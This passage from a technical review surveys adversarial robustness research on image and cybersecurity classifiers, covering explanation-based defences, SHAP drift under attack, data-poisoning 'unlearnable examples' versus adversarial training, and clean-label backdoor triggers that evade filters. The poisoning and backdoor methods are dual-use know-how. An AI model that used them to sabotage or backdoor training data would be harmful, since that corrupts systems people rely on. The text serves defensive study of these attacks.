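| Int, true class only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 plus adversarial loss | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

The version that penalises only the true class's map does badly at 8/255, as the argument predicts. The lead over adversarial training is less convincing, because Boopathy and colleagues tested 200 images and their adversarially trained network was weak. Three years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reported higher robust accuracy than any figure in the 8/255 column.

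On handwritten digits, the penalty helped most against perturbations larger than those used in training. At the training budget of 0.3, adversarial training kept 89.0% accuracy and Int2 kept 84.5%. At 0.4, accuracy fell to zero with adversarial training and to 38.5% with Int2.

The proof also doesn't require the map to be readable. It uses only the fact that the entries add up to the score, so it would hold even for a map whose only entry is the score itself. The penalty works by stopping perturbations from changing the scores, and it finds those perturbations by the same kind of search as adversarial training.

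An explanation can be stable even when the classifier relies on the wrong features. For example, a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them could have a stable explanation that highlights the water. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises this objection to methods that only stabilise explanations, and adds a second penalty for explanations that highlight the wrong features.

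### Suppressing features that LIME flags

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use explanations to decide which features a network should stop using. They first train a ResNet-18 normally, then flag a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

- LIME gives it a high importance that a separate reference network, a ResNet-50, does not support.
- The network's output is very sensitive to it, again without support from the reference network.
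- Its LIME importance varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

They mask the flagged features, penalise the network's gradients for those features, and retrain on a loss that includes adversarial examples. They then recompute the explanations and repeat.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.01 rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, it rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same attacks rose from 23.06% to 41.96% for the multi-step attack and from 11.38% to 24.62% for the one-step attack.

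Wang and colleagues compared the refined network with an unrefined baseline. The refinement includes adversarial training, which produces large gains without LIME, so these figures don't show how much LIME contributed. They also ran no adaptive attack, so the network's true robustness may be lower than reported.

CIFAR-10-C adds fog, blur and noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Under the one-step attack at 0.03, the refined network averages 82.45% on these degraded images but only 50.05% on the originals, while the baseline scores about 22% on both. Degraded images should be harder to classify, so Wang and colleagues may have trained the refined network differently for this test.

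Their theoretical argument also has a gap. It gives a minimum size for a successful perturbation, but leaves the flagged features out of the calculation because their gradients are small. But under an ℓ∞ budget, a thousand features with gradients of 0.01 have the same combined effect as one feature with a gradient of 10. The ResNet-50 is also not a safe standard for which features are meaningful, because an ordinary ResNet-50 had 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet in tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

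### Attacks that shift SHAP explanations

Security analysts use SHAP attributions to decide how to respond to an alert, so an attack that changes the attributions can mislead them even if the alert is correct. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) studied small neural networks that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. A one-step attack that could move every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations cut the phishing detector's accuracy from about 91% to 30%. It also changed the SHAP values, mostly for the features with the steepest gradients.

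The Robustness Index measures resistance to attack as the average accuracy over all attack budgets from zero to the maximum. Adversarial training raised the phishing detector's index from 0.61 to 0.71 against the one-step attack and from 0.72 to 0.87 against a ten-step attack.

The ten-step attack did less damage than the one-step attack, even though it should be stronger. In a follow-up, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey traced this to the step size. On the intrusion data, the index was 0.713 under the one-step attack and 0.761 under the ten-step attack with steps of 0.01. With steps of 0.05, it fell to 0.679. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, which explains much of the result, though Rajhans and Khawarey attribute it to the way the attack returns each step to the allowed range.

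#### What the stability index measures

The follow-up also introduces an Explainability Stability Index. For each budget ε, let D(ε) be the average absolute change in the SHAP values. The index is

1 − average over ε of D(ε)/D(ε_max)

The index is 0.5 if the explanations shift steadily as the budget grows, and close to zero if they already shift the full amount at the smallest budget.

Dividing by D(ε_max) removes the size of the shift, so a model whose attributions barely move can get the same score as one whose attributions change completely. On encrypted network traffic, the SHAP values of a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) moved about ten times as far as those of a random forest. XGBoost still had the better index, 0.176 against 0.093, because its attributions shifted more gradually. The tenfold difference is also hard to interpret, since the software reports SHAP values in different units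 for the two models. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge both problems and recommend using the index mainly to study one model at different budgets.

SHAP values can stay steady even when the data has changed. *FMMO* (2026) describes tests in which noise altered the data enough for a separate detector to flag it, while the five most important features and their average SHAP values stayed the same.

#### Failed attacks on tree models

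The follow-up's more important warning is that attacks such as ZOO can work poorly on tree models. These models have no usable gradients, so ZOO estimates them by changing each feature slightly and measuring the output. But a tree model's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of the model's thresholds, so most small changes have no effect. The estimated gradient is then zero, and ZOO moves almost at random.

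Square Attack doesn't need gradients because it tries random changes and keeps the ones that worsen the model's performance. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that AutoAttack includes it, which makes inflated scores less likely. The table gives the Robustness Index of XGBoost under the two attacks.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under Square Attack |
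|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| Network intrusions | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| Traffic from connected devices | 99.8% | 0.973 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.438 |

ZOO hardly affected the phishing model's predictions, and letting it refine its estimate ten times as often made no difference. Testing only with ZOO would therefore make attacks in general seem to have little effect on the model. ZOO's perturbations still shifted the model's SHAP values, so an attack too weak to change a prediction can change the reasons an analyst sees for it.

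Square Attack may overstate what a real attacker could do, because it changes each feature separately and can produce combinations of byte and packet counts that no real traffic would have. It is also useful for defence. When Rajhans and Khawarey added Square Attack examples to the phishing model's training data, the model's index under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

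## Adversarial training on image sets poisoned in every example

The image classifiers in the last section were trained on clean data and attacked only at test time. Availability poisoning instead ruins a classifier by changing its training images too slightly to notice, while leaving all the labels correct. In the most studied form, the attacker changes every training image.

Few saboteurs can alter every image in a training set, but the owner of the images can. Much of the research therefore treats the poison as a form of protection and calls the altered images unlearnable examples. A social media company could slightly alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who scraped them to train a face recognition system would get a useless one. The mathematics is the same as for sabotage, but here the "attacker" is protecting people's privacy from a "defender" who uses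 their pictures without permission.

### Adversarial examples as poison

Ideally, the attacker would choose the perturbations that maximize the trained classifier's error on clean test images. Finding them exactly would require calculating how each small change affects the whole course of training, which is infeasible for deep networks. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that the attacker can skip this calculation. They trained a network on clean images, turned every training image into an ordinary adversarial example against that network, and kept the correct labels. A picture of a dog might then contain faint cat features but still be labeled "dog".

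A new classifier trained on such pictures learns to treat faint cat features as evidence for "dog". Real cats have those features too, so the classifier labels them as dogs. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same kind of perturbation in their relabelled sets, but they gave each picture the label that matched the added features.

With changes of up to 8/255, the poison cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%. Halving the limit to 4/255 still brought accuracy down to 40.14%. Four other architectures ended up between 6% and 11% at the 8/255 limit, so the attacker doesn't need to know which network the defender will train.

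On ImageNet, perturbations that only pushed each image away from its own class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. When the attacker instead pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class, accuracy fell to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, undirected attacks push most images into a few of them. The added features would then reveal little about the label, so the new classifier would gain less accuracy from learning them.

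Several checks support their explanation of the damage. The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the unaltered versions, so for this network the clean images are the adversarial examples. Its mistakes on clean test images also followed the attacker's choices. If the attacker had pushed dogs towards "cat", the network labelled clean cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues changed the label of each altered image to the class that the original network saw in it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. A defender can't repair the data this way without the attacker's network or the clean data to train a similar one.

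#### Clean images in the mix

The poison is much less effective if the defender also has some clean data. Adding poisoned images to the clean ones helped very little, but it also did little harm. Training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone gave 82.30% accuracy, and adding the other nine tenths in poisoned form gave 85.34%. With four fifths of the data clean, accuracy was 93.90% without the poisoned images and 93.65% with them.

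That makes the method weak as sabotage, but it may be enough for someone protecting their own pictures. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. Accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

Most simple defences failed when every image was poisoned. Accuracy was 11.94% with blurred training images, 6.55% with added random noise, and 15.86% with blended pairs of images and their labels, compared with 83.01% for adversarial training.

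### A bound on the error on clean images

Tao and colleagues had proposed adversarial training as a defence and proved a theorem that helps explain why it works. Let x be an original image and x′ its poisoned version, which differs from x by at most ε. During adversarial training with the same budget, the defender looks for the worst input within ε of x′. Distance is the same in both directions, so if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′. The original image is therefore one of the inputs that the defender's search covers, and the worst loss in that search is at least as large as the loss on the original:

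L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x′ + δ), y)

For example, suppose a colour value in the original is 100 and the attacker raises it to 108. A defender with a budget of 8 steps considers every value from 100 to 116, which includes the original. Averaging over all images gives the theorem that the average loss on clean data (clean risk) is at most the average worst-case loss on the poisoned data (adversarial risk). A defender who makes the adversarial risk small therefore also makes the clean risk small, without seeing a clean image.

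The proof doesn't depend on the classifier, the loss, the norm or how the attacker chose the perturbations. It requires correct labels, and the defender's set of changes must cover the attacker's. If the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, the original image may lie outside the search, and the guarantee no longer holds. A larger budget preserves the guarantee, but the worst-case loss may then be far above the loss on clean images.

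### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tao and colleagues also analyzed a model much like that of Tsipras and colleagues, except that the strong feature has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label and, like the weak features, independent random noise with a variance of 1. For example, the model could have 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.01 each, and an attacker who can shift any feature by up to 0.02.

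A linear classifier gives the strong feature a weight w₁ and each weak feature a weight w. On clean data, its average score in favour of the right class is

m = w₁·1 + 10,000·w·0.01 = w₁ + 100w

and the noise in that score has a standard deviation of

s = √(w₁² + 10,000·w²)

The classifier is right whenever the score is positive. This happens with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

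In this model, the best weights for ordinary training are the means of the features in the training data, which are 1 and 0.01 on clean data.

Now suppose the attacker moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01. Ordinary training then gives each one a weight of −0.01. On clean test data, the weak features count as evidence for the wrong class, and together they exactly cancel the strong feature. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 avoids this. If a weak feature has a negative weight, the worst allowed change moves its mean to +0.01, which makes it evidence for the wrong class. If the weight is positive, the worst change moves the mean to −0.03, which has the same effect. The best weight is therefore zero, and the classifier uses only the strong feature.

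The attacker could also raise the means of the weak features from 0.01 to 0.03. These features still point to the right class, but ordinary training now gives them three times the proper weight, so their noise has too much influence. In adversarial training, the worst-case change subtracts 0.02 from every mean. This leaves 0.98 for the strong feature and 0.01 for each weak one, almost the same as in the clean data.

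| Training | w₁ | w | m | s | m/s | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 92.1% |
| Ordinary, weak features reversed | 1 | −0.01 | 0 | 1.414 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Adversarial, weak features reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Ordinary, weak features strengthened | 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 3.162 | 1.265 | 89.7% |
| Adversarial, weak features strengthened | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.400 | 1.414 | 92.1% |

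The theorem's guaranteed minimum for clean accuracy is close to the measured value on both datasets. On the reversed data, the adversarially trained classifier has 83.6% accuracy under the worst allowed changes, so the theorem guarantees clean accuracy of at least 83.6%, and the measured value is 84.1%. On the strengthened data, the guarantee is 91.9% and the measured value is 92.1%.

Reversal does more harm as the number of weak features grows. With 50,000 of them, it would cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier to about 5%, while an adversarially trained one would stay at 84.1%.

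The two recoveries have different causes. After reversal, adversarial training works by dropping the features that the attacker can control, as the case for stable features predicts. After strengthening, it keeps all 10,000 of those features and only corrects their weights. High clean accuracy after adversarial training therefore does not prove that a classifier relies on robust features.

### Six poisons on CIFAR-10

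Tao and colleagues then tested the defence on photographs against six poisons, each with a budget of 8/255. Two correspond to the attacks in the model. One pushes each image towards a wrong class, as Fowl and colleagues did, and the other pushes it further towards its own class. Two more do the same but add one pattern to all images of a class. The fifth adds a random pattern for each class, unrelated to anything in natural images. The sixth, which other researchers had designed, trains a network to produce the perturbations. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

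| Training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Pushed towards their own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Shared pattern of a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Shared pattern of their own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| Random pattern for each class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
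| Perturbations from a trained network | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |

Accuracy falls to between 9.40% and 61.35% with ordinary training but stays between 82.84% and 86.74% with adversarial training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two between the adversarially trained models may be chance. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes barely helped (middle column), so the defender needs to search for the worst-case disturbance rather than use just any disturbance during training.

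Surprisingly, the network learned almost nothing from the animals and vehicles in the pictures with random patterns, although both were still plainly visible. A faint pattern that is identical in every picture of a class is easier to learn. The attacker adds a new non-robust feature that predicts the training labels perfectly and is absent at test time, rather than exploiting weaknesses in natural images.

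The random patterns were also the easiest poison to remove. In a separate ℓ2 test with an attacker's budget of 0.5, a defender's budget of about 0.1 was enough to undo most of their damage. The other poisons needed budgets of about 0.25 to 0.4 for the best results. The theorem requires the full 0.5, but these attacks didn't use their budget optimally.

The main drawback, as always with adversarial training, is lower accuracy. A defender who uses it on clean data loses more than nine points here, and Fowl and colleagues cite a loss of 28 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from 76.13% to 47.91%. This makes the choice difficult for someone who suspects poison but isn't sure. Collecting some clean images may have a smaller downside. Tao and colleagues found that adding clean data improved ordinary training on a poisoned set of house numbers, and they recommend combining the two methods.

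#### When the misleading feature is easy to see

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues bears more directly on interpretability. It uses images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, with all the zeros paired with cars and all the ones with trucks. An ordinary VGG-16 network learned to classify the images by the digit alone. When Tao and colleagues randomised the digits in the test images, its accuracy fell to 49.1%, no better than guessing.

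Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training on these images with the same perturbation budget for every pixel, and got 51.6% accuracy on the randomised test. Tao and colleagues instead allowed perturbations to change the digit completely but not the photograph, and accuracy on that test rose to 91.2%.

A handwritten digit is about as recognisable as a feature can be, and it is also fairly robust under an ordinary limit on pixel changes. Adversarial training removed the classifier's reliance on it only because the defenders already knew the digit was misleading and chose the allowed changes accordingly. Adversarial training alone can't identify which features a person would want the classifier to use.

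### Poisoning the features that robust classifiers use

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* that poison can substantially hurt an adversarially trained model even when the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. Many researchers had assumed otherwise after the results above. Their poison makes images from different classes share the features that robust models use. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in a network's feature space, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class.

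With the perturbation budgets for the poison and for adversarial training both at 8/255, the poison lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier by 13.31 percentage points, seven times as much as earlier methods did. Discarding 83% of the training data would have lowered accuracy by about as much.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which applies here because the labels are correct and the defender's budget covers the attacker's. The theorem guarantees that the clean risk is no higher than the adversarial risk on the poisoned data, but not that the defender can make that adversarial risk small. If the poison moves the classes so close together that no trained network can separate them under further changes of 8/255, the adversarial risk stays high, and the clean risk can be high too without violating the bound.

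A classifier with a single feature illustrates the problem. The feature has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label, and the attacker and the defender can each perturb it by up to 0.6. The feature is robust because a test-time attack can lower its mean only to 0.4. However, the poison lowers the mean in the training data to 0.4, and the perturbations in adversarial training lower it by another 0.6, to −0.2. The defender therefore does best to ignore the feature and guess. This gives 50% for both the adversarial accuracy on the poisoned data and the clean accuracy, as the theorem allows.

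The feature survives one change of size 0.6 but not two in a row. At equal budgets, adversarial training is certain to learn a feature from poisoned data only if the feature can withstand twice the attacker's budget. The strong feature in the earlier model easily met this condition, since its mean was 1 and the budget was 0.02. Photographs probably have many features that can withstand the budget once but not twice.

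The guarantee is weak for photographs even without poison. The adversarially trained models in Bunzel's review average 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For such models trained on clean data, the theorem would guarantee only about 53% clean accuracy, while they average 87.5%. The high figures in the table of six poisons are therefore mostly an experimental finding about those poisons, and the theorem does not rule out a much more effective one.

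*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later tested the poison of Wen and colleagues on both ordinary and adversarial training. The poison lowered the accuracy of adversarial training at 8/255 from 85.10% to 75.72%, a smaller drop than in the original paper. Ordinary training on the same images still reached 91.96%, compared with 94.45% on clean data. An ordinary classifier can probably use faint features that this poison leaves mostly intact, which a robust classifier has learned to ignore.

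Relying on robust features thus changes which poison works. It also limits the damage, since these poisons lower a robust classifier's accuracy by about 9 to 13 points, while the best poisons against ordinary training lower accuracy by more than 80. But a defender can't assume that the attacker will choose a poison that fails against the defender's training method. Wen and colleagues also demonstrated a hybrid that can poison both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

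### Poison that raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness

Most of this research measures only accuracy on clean images, although people usually choose adversarial training because they expect attacks at test time. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked whether adversarial training on poisoned data still produces a robust model. They call poisoning that targets this robustness a stability attack.

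Their poison pushes each image further towards its own class. They call these changes hypocritical perturbations because the changes seem to help the classifier. The table shows their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255 for both the attacker and the defender. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, also at 8/255.

| Data | Clean accuracy, clean training set | Clean accuracy, poisoned training set | Robust accuracy, clean training set | Robust accuracy, poisoned training set |
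|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% | 88.07% | 46.99% | 35.44% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 12.53% |

On all four datasets, the poison raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. A developer who checked only clean test accuracy would conclude that the data was unusually good. Four earlier poisons, including the one from Fowl and colleagues, changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about two points.

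#### The same model under attack

The model with 10,000 weak features shows why this happens. Suppose the attacker raises the mean of every feature by 0.02, to 1.02 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 subtracts exactly what the attacker added. The resulting weights are 1 and 0.01, the same as after ordinary training on clean data, so the poison has cancelled the defence.

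This classifier gets 92.1% on clean data. At test time, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 lowers the strong feature's mean from 1 to 0.98 and moves the weak features from 0.01 to −0.01. The average score becomes

0.98 + 10,000·0.01·(−0.01) = −0.02

and accuracy drops to 49.4%. Adversarial training on clean data would have given the weak features no weight, for an accuracy of 84.1% on clean inputs and 83.6% under attack. As in the experiments, the poison makes clean accuracy better and robust accuracy worse.

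The 2021 analysis counts the earlier recovery from 89.7% to 92.1% as a success for clean accuracy, but the recovered classifier fails completely on robustness. It had kept the weak features too, and the same test-time attack would cut its accuracy to about 49%.

#### A larger budget for the defender

The defender needs a budget of at least 0.03 to remove the weak features in this model, which is the attacker's budget plus the original strength of a weak feature. Tao and colleagues proved that with a smaller budget, the classifier still relies on all of the weak features.

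They proved that twice the attacker's budget is enough for data in general, by extending the argument from 2021. A poisoned training image is within ε of the original, and a test-time attack can move the original by another ε in any direction. Every attacked version is therefore within 2ε of the poisoned image, so a defender who searches that far will cover it. This is again an upper bound on risk, so it helps only if the defender can keep the adversarial risk low with a budget that large.

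In practice, adversarial training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images worked best with a budget of 14/255, less than double the usual 8/255. It gave 48.63% robust accuracy, slightly better than training on clean data with the usual budget, but clean accuracy fell to 80.00%. Smoothing the images or cutting out parts of them also raised robust accuracy, but by less.

A real defender would have to find the right budget without knowing the attacker's, and each attempt requires another training run that takes a lot of compute. The attack must poison nearly the whole training set to work, a weakness it shares with the poison of Fowl and colleagues. When a tenth of the images were clean, adversarial training on the full mixture reached 41.51% accuracy under a simpler attack than AutoAttack. Training on the clean tenth alone gave 30.65%, so the defender did better by keeping the poisoned images.

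### Recent poisons and adversarial training

Several newer poisons, like that of Wen and colleagues, make classes harder to separate. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data. They estimate it from how much the classes overlap in a network's feature space, and change the images by at most 8/255 to increase the overlap. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, and ordinary training on the altered images gave 28.12% accuracy.

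This poison still works when the defender has clean data. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the other half in poisoned form reduced it to 69.68%. If this result holds up, the method can harm classifiers whose developers took most of their data from other sources, which the poison of Fowl and colleagues can't do.

The word "provably" in the title overstates the result. The proof shows that the optimisation never lowers the estimated Bayes error, but it doesn't establish how far the estimate will rise or how badly a classifier will do on clean images. The estimate also describes how one network represents the images. The lowest possible error on them can't really be near 25%, because people can still recognise the altered pictures.

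Zhang and colleagues report 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on their poisoned images, about 21 points below the 95.12% they got from ordinary training on clean images. But adversarial training lowered accuracy by about nine points even without poison in both the 2021 experiments and those of Zhu and colleagues, so the poison probably accounts for a little over half of the drop. That would make it about as harmful to robust classifiers as the poison from Wen and colleagues.

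#### Collapsing the features of each class

Zhu and colleagues compared ten poisons, including their own, at several defence budgets. They argue that poisons work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for poisoned ones. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one set of features from the other. Across the methods they compared, larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

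Zhu and colleagues dispute a popular alternative explanation, that poisons give the network a shortcut so simple that a linear classifier could use it. They report that some effective poisons aren't linearly separable, and that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still get more than 30% of clean test images right, while deep networks drop to about 10%.

Their own poison, MI-UE, makes all images of a class look nearly identical to the network while keeping the classes distinct. The network can then fit the labels without learning much about how one cat differs from another. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with an attacker's budget of 8/255.

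| Poison | Ordinary training | Defence at 2/255 | Defence at 4/255 | Defence at 6/255 | Defence at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Fowl and colleagues | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| Wen and colleagues | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Adversarial training with half of the attacker's budget almost completely undoes the older poison. The poison from Wen and colleagues lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points under ordinary training but by 9 to 12 points at each of the four defence budgets, as expected if it targets the features that remain after robust training. MI-UE harms both ordinary and robust classifiers. It lowers accuracy by 14.54 points at 8/255, where the theorem applies, and leaves accuracy at only 45.55% at 6/255, where the theorem no longer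 applies. Two earlier poisons designed to survive adversarial training, REM and SEM, had little or no effect once the defender's budget reached 6/255.

Some defences work better against MI-UE than adversarial training. Ordinary training on poisoned images after strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, gave 80.86% accuracy, close to the 81.35% from clean images compressed the same way. Cleaning the poisoned images with a diffusion model gave 86.18%. The poisoned images evidently still contain most of the information needed to train a classifier, but adversarial training fails to extract it.

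#### Changes outside the pixel budget

Compression works because these poisons are mostly fine detail, so an attacker can respond with coarser changes. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a normal pixel perturbation with a colour shift that raises or lowers the red, green and blue values of the whole picture by fixed amounts for each class. A uniform shift has no fine detail for compression to remove. The survey describes another method with a similar aim, which hides a second image with recognisable content inside each training picture.

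Wang and colleagues limit the colour shift by scores of how similar the altered picture looks to the original, rather than by the largest change to a pixel, so their poison doesn't meet the conditions of the 2021 theorem. For instance, if a shift made every picture of a class 20 steps redder, a defender who searched 8 steps in each direction would never reach the original image. Wang and colleagues report that their poison left classifiers with lower average accuracy across seven defences than 12 earlier poisons did.

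In principle, the defender could restore the guarantee by allowing such colour shifts during adversarial training, since the proof works for any measure of distance. But the defender would have to guess what kind of change the attacker made, much as the defenders in the digit experiment had to know that the digits were misleading. Wang and colleagues tested two defences designed with knowledge of both the pixel and the colour changes, and report that the poison remained effective on four networks.

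## Backdoor triggers in adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training can often undo availability poisoning, which relies on faint changes, but a backdoor trigger can be plainly visible. In some experiments adversarial training removes the backdoor, and in others it makes the backdoor much easier to plant.

### Higher attack success after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a sticker in the bottom-right corner of some training images. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and 21 by 21 pixels on the larger images of ImageNet. This was a clean-label attack, so they added the sticker only to images that already belonged to the attacker's target class. They altered half of that class, which is 5% of the training set when there are ten classes.

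For each dataset, one network was trained normally and one adversarially on the same poisoned images. The ℓ∞ budget, as a fraction of the full pixel range, was 8/255 for photographs and 0.3 for digits.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
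| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the attack more successful on all three datasets, and the gap remained when the attack was weaker. With stickers on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time against the ordinary network and 88.9% against the robust one. With a single pixel as the trigger, the figures were 31.1% and 69.8%. Weng and colleagues also found the gap with ℓ2 training and with networks with twice as many filters per layer.

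Penalizing the size of a network's input gradient, another way to make it more robust, also made the backdoor more effective on CIFAR-10. As the strength of the penalty rose from 0 to 0.035, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 13.2%, and the backdoor's success rate rose from 45.3% to 99.3%.

### The trigger as a robust feature

According to one of the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, the trigger is itself a robust feature that helps predict the label, and robust training makes many competing features useless. A perturbation of 8 steps per pixel can reverse a faint texture, but it can't hide a sticker that differs from its surroundings by 200 steps.

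A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an ordinary network already gives the correct class a probability of 99% for an image with a sticker. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.01, so learning the sticker can reduce the loss by at most 0.01. In adversarial training, the worst-case changes might lower the probability to 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The sticker survives those changes, so learning it could reduce the loss by almost 70 times as much.

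This reasoning applies mainly to clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, the usual form, the attacker also changes the labels of the triggered images. The images' natural features then conflict with their labels, so learning the trigger greatly helps even an ordinarily trained network fit them. Weng and colleagues told the reviewers that dirty-label attacks succeeded about equally often with ordinary and adversarial training.

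The NeurIPS meta-review recommended presenting the finding as a difference in which features networks use, rather than as a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. That reading is safer because a general trade-off would suggest that no defence could provide both.

The mechanism is less well supported than the effect. The evidence for it is mainly saliency maps for two ImageNet pictures, which one reviewer still considered too weak after seeing the additional experiments. The gradient penalty results also fit the explanation only partly. With the weakest penalty, robust accuracy was 0.7%, so the network presumably still relied on faint features, but backdoor success had already risen to 80.2%.

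Adversarial training can also make attacks with inconspicuous triggers more successful. When Weng and colleagues removed the blue from a small region of each picture, adversarial training raised the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. They describe this trigger as non-robust from a human perspective. Under the formal definition, however, it can be robust, because lowering a blue value from 100 to 0 is a much larger change than 8 steps.

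#### Poisoned images that filters miss

Some defences search the training set for images that produce unusual activations in a network. Weng and colleagues tested one, spectral signatures, by having it remove as many images from the target class as the attacker had altered. It did about as well as random removal would have. On CIFAR-10, 50.1% of the removed images were poisoned when 50% of the class was poisoned, 10.6% when 10% was, and 5.2% when 5% was.

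The filter worked better on an ordinary network under a dirty-label attack, where 81.6% of the images it removed at the highest poisoning rate were poisoned. But the two cases differ in both training method and labelling. Poisoned images with correct labels may be harder to tell apart from the rest of their class, whatever the training method.

### Pixel changes and spatial distortions

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that a backdoor's success depends on the perturbations a defender trains against. They added a 3-by-3 checkerboard to 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing any labels. Under ℓ∞ training, attack success rose with the perturbation budget and was 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255, attack success dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only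 about 70%.

They call Weng and colleagues' findings incomplete because the experiments ignored the size of the perturbation budget. That isn't quite fair, because Weng and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 62.8%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

The amount of poison may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues altered 2,500 images, while Gao and colleagues altered only 250. The attack at 16/255 may have failed because a network that struggles to fit its training data at that budget doesn't learn a pattern that appears in so few images. Adversarial training probably didn't cover the trigger, since a budget of 16/255 is far too small to erase a high-contrast checkerboard.

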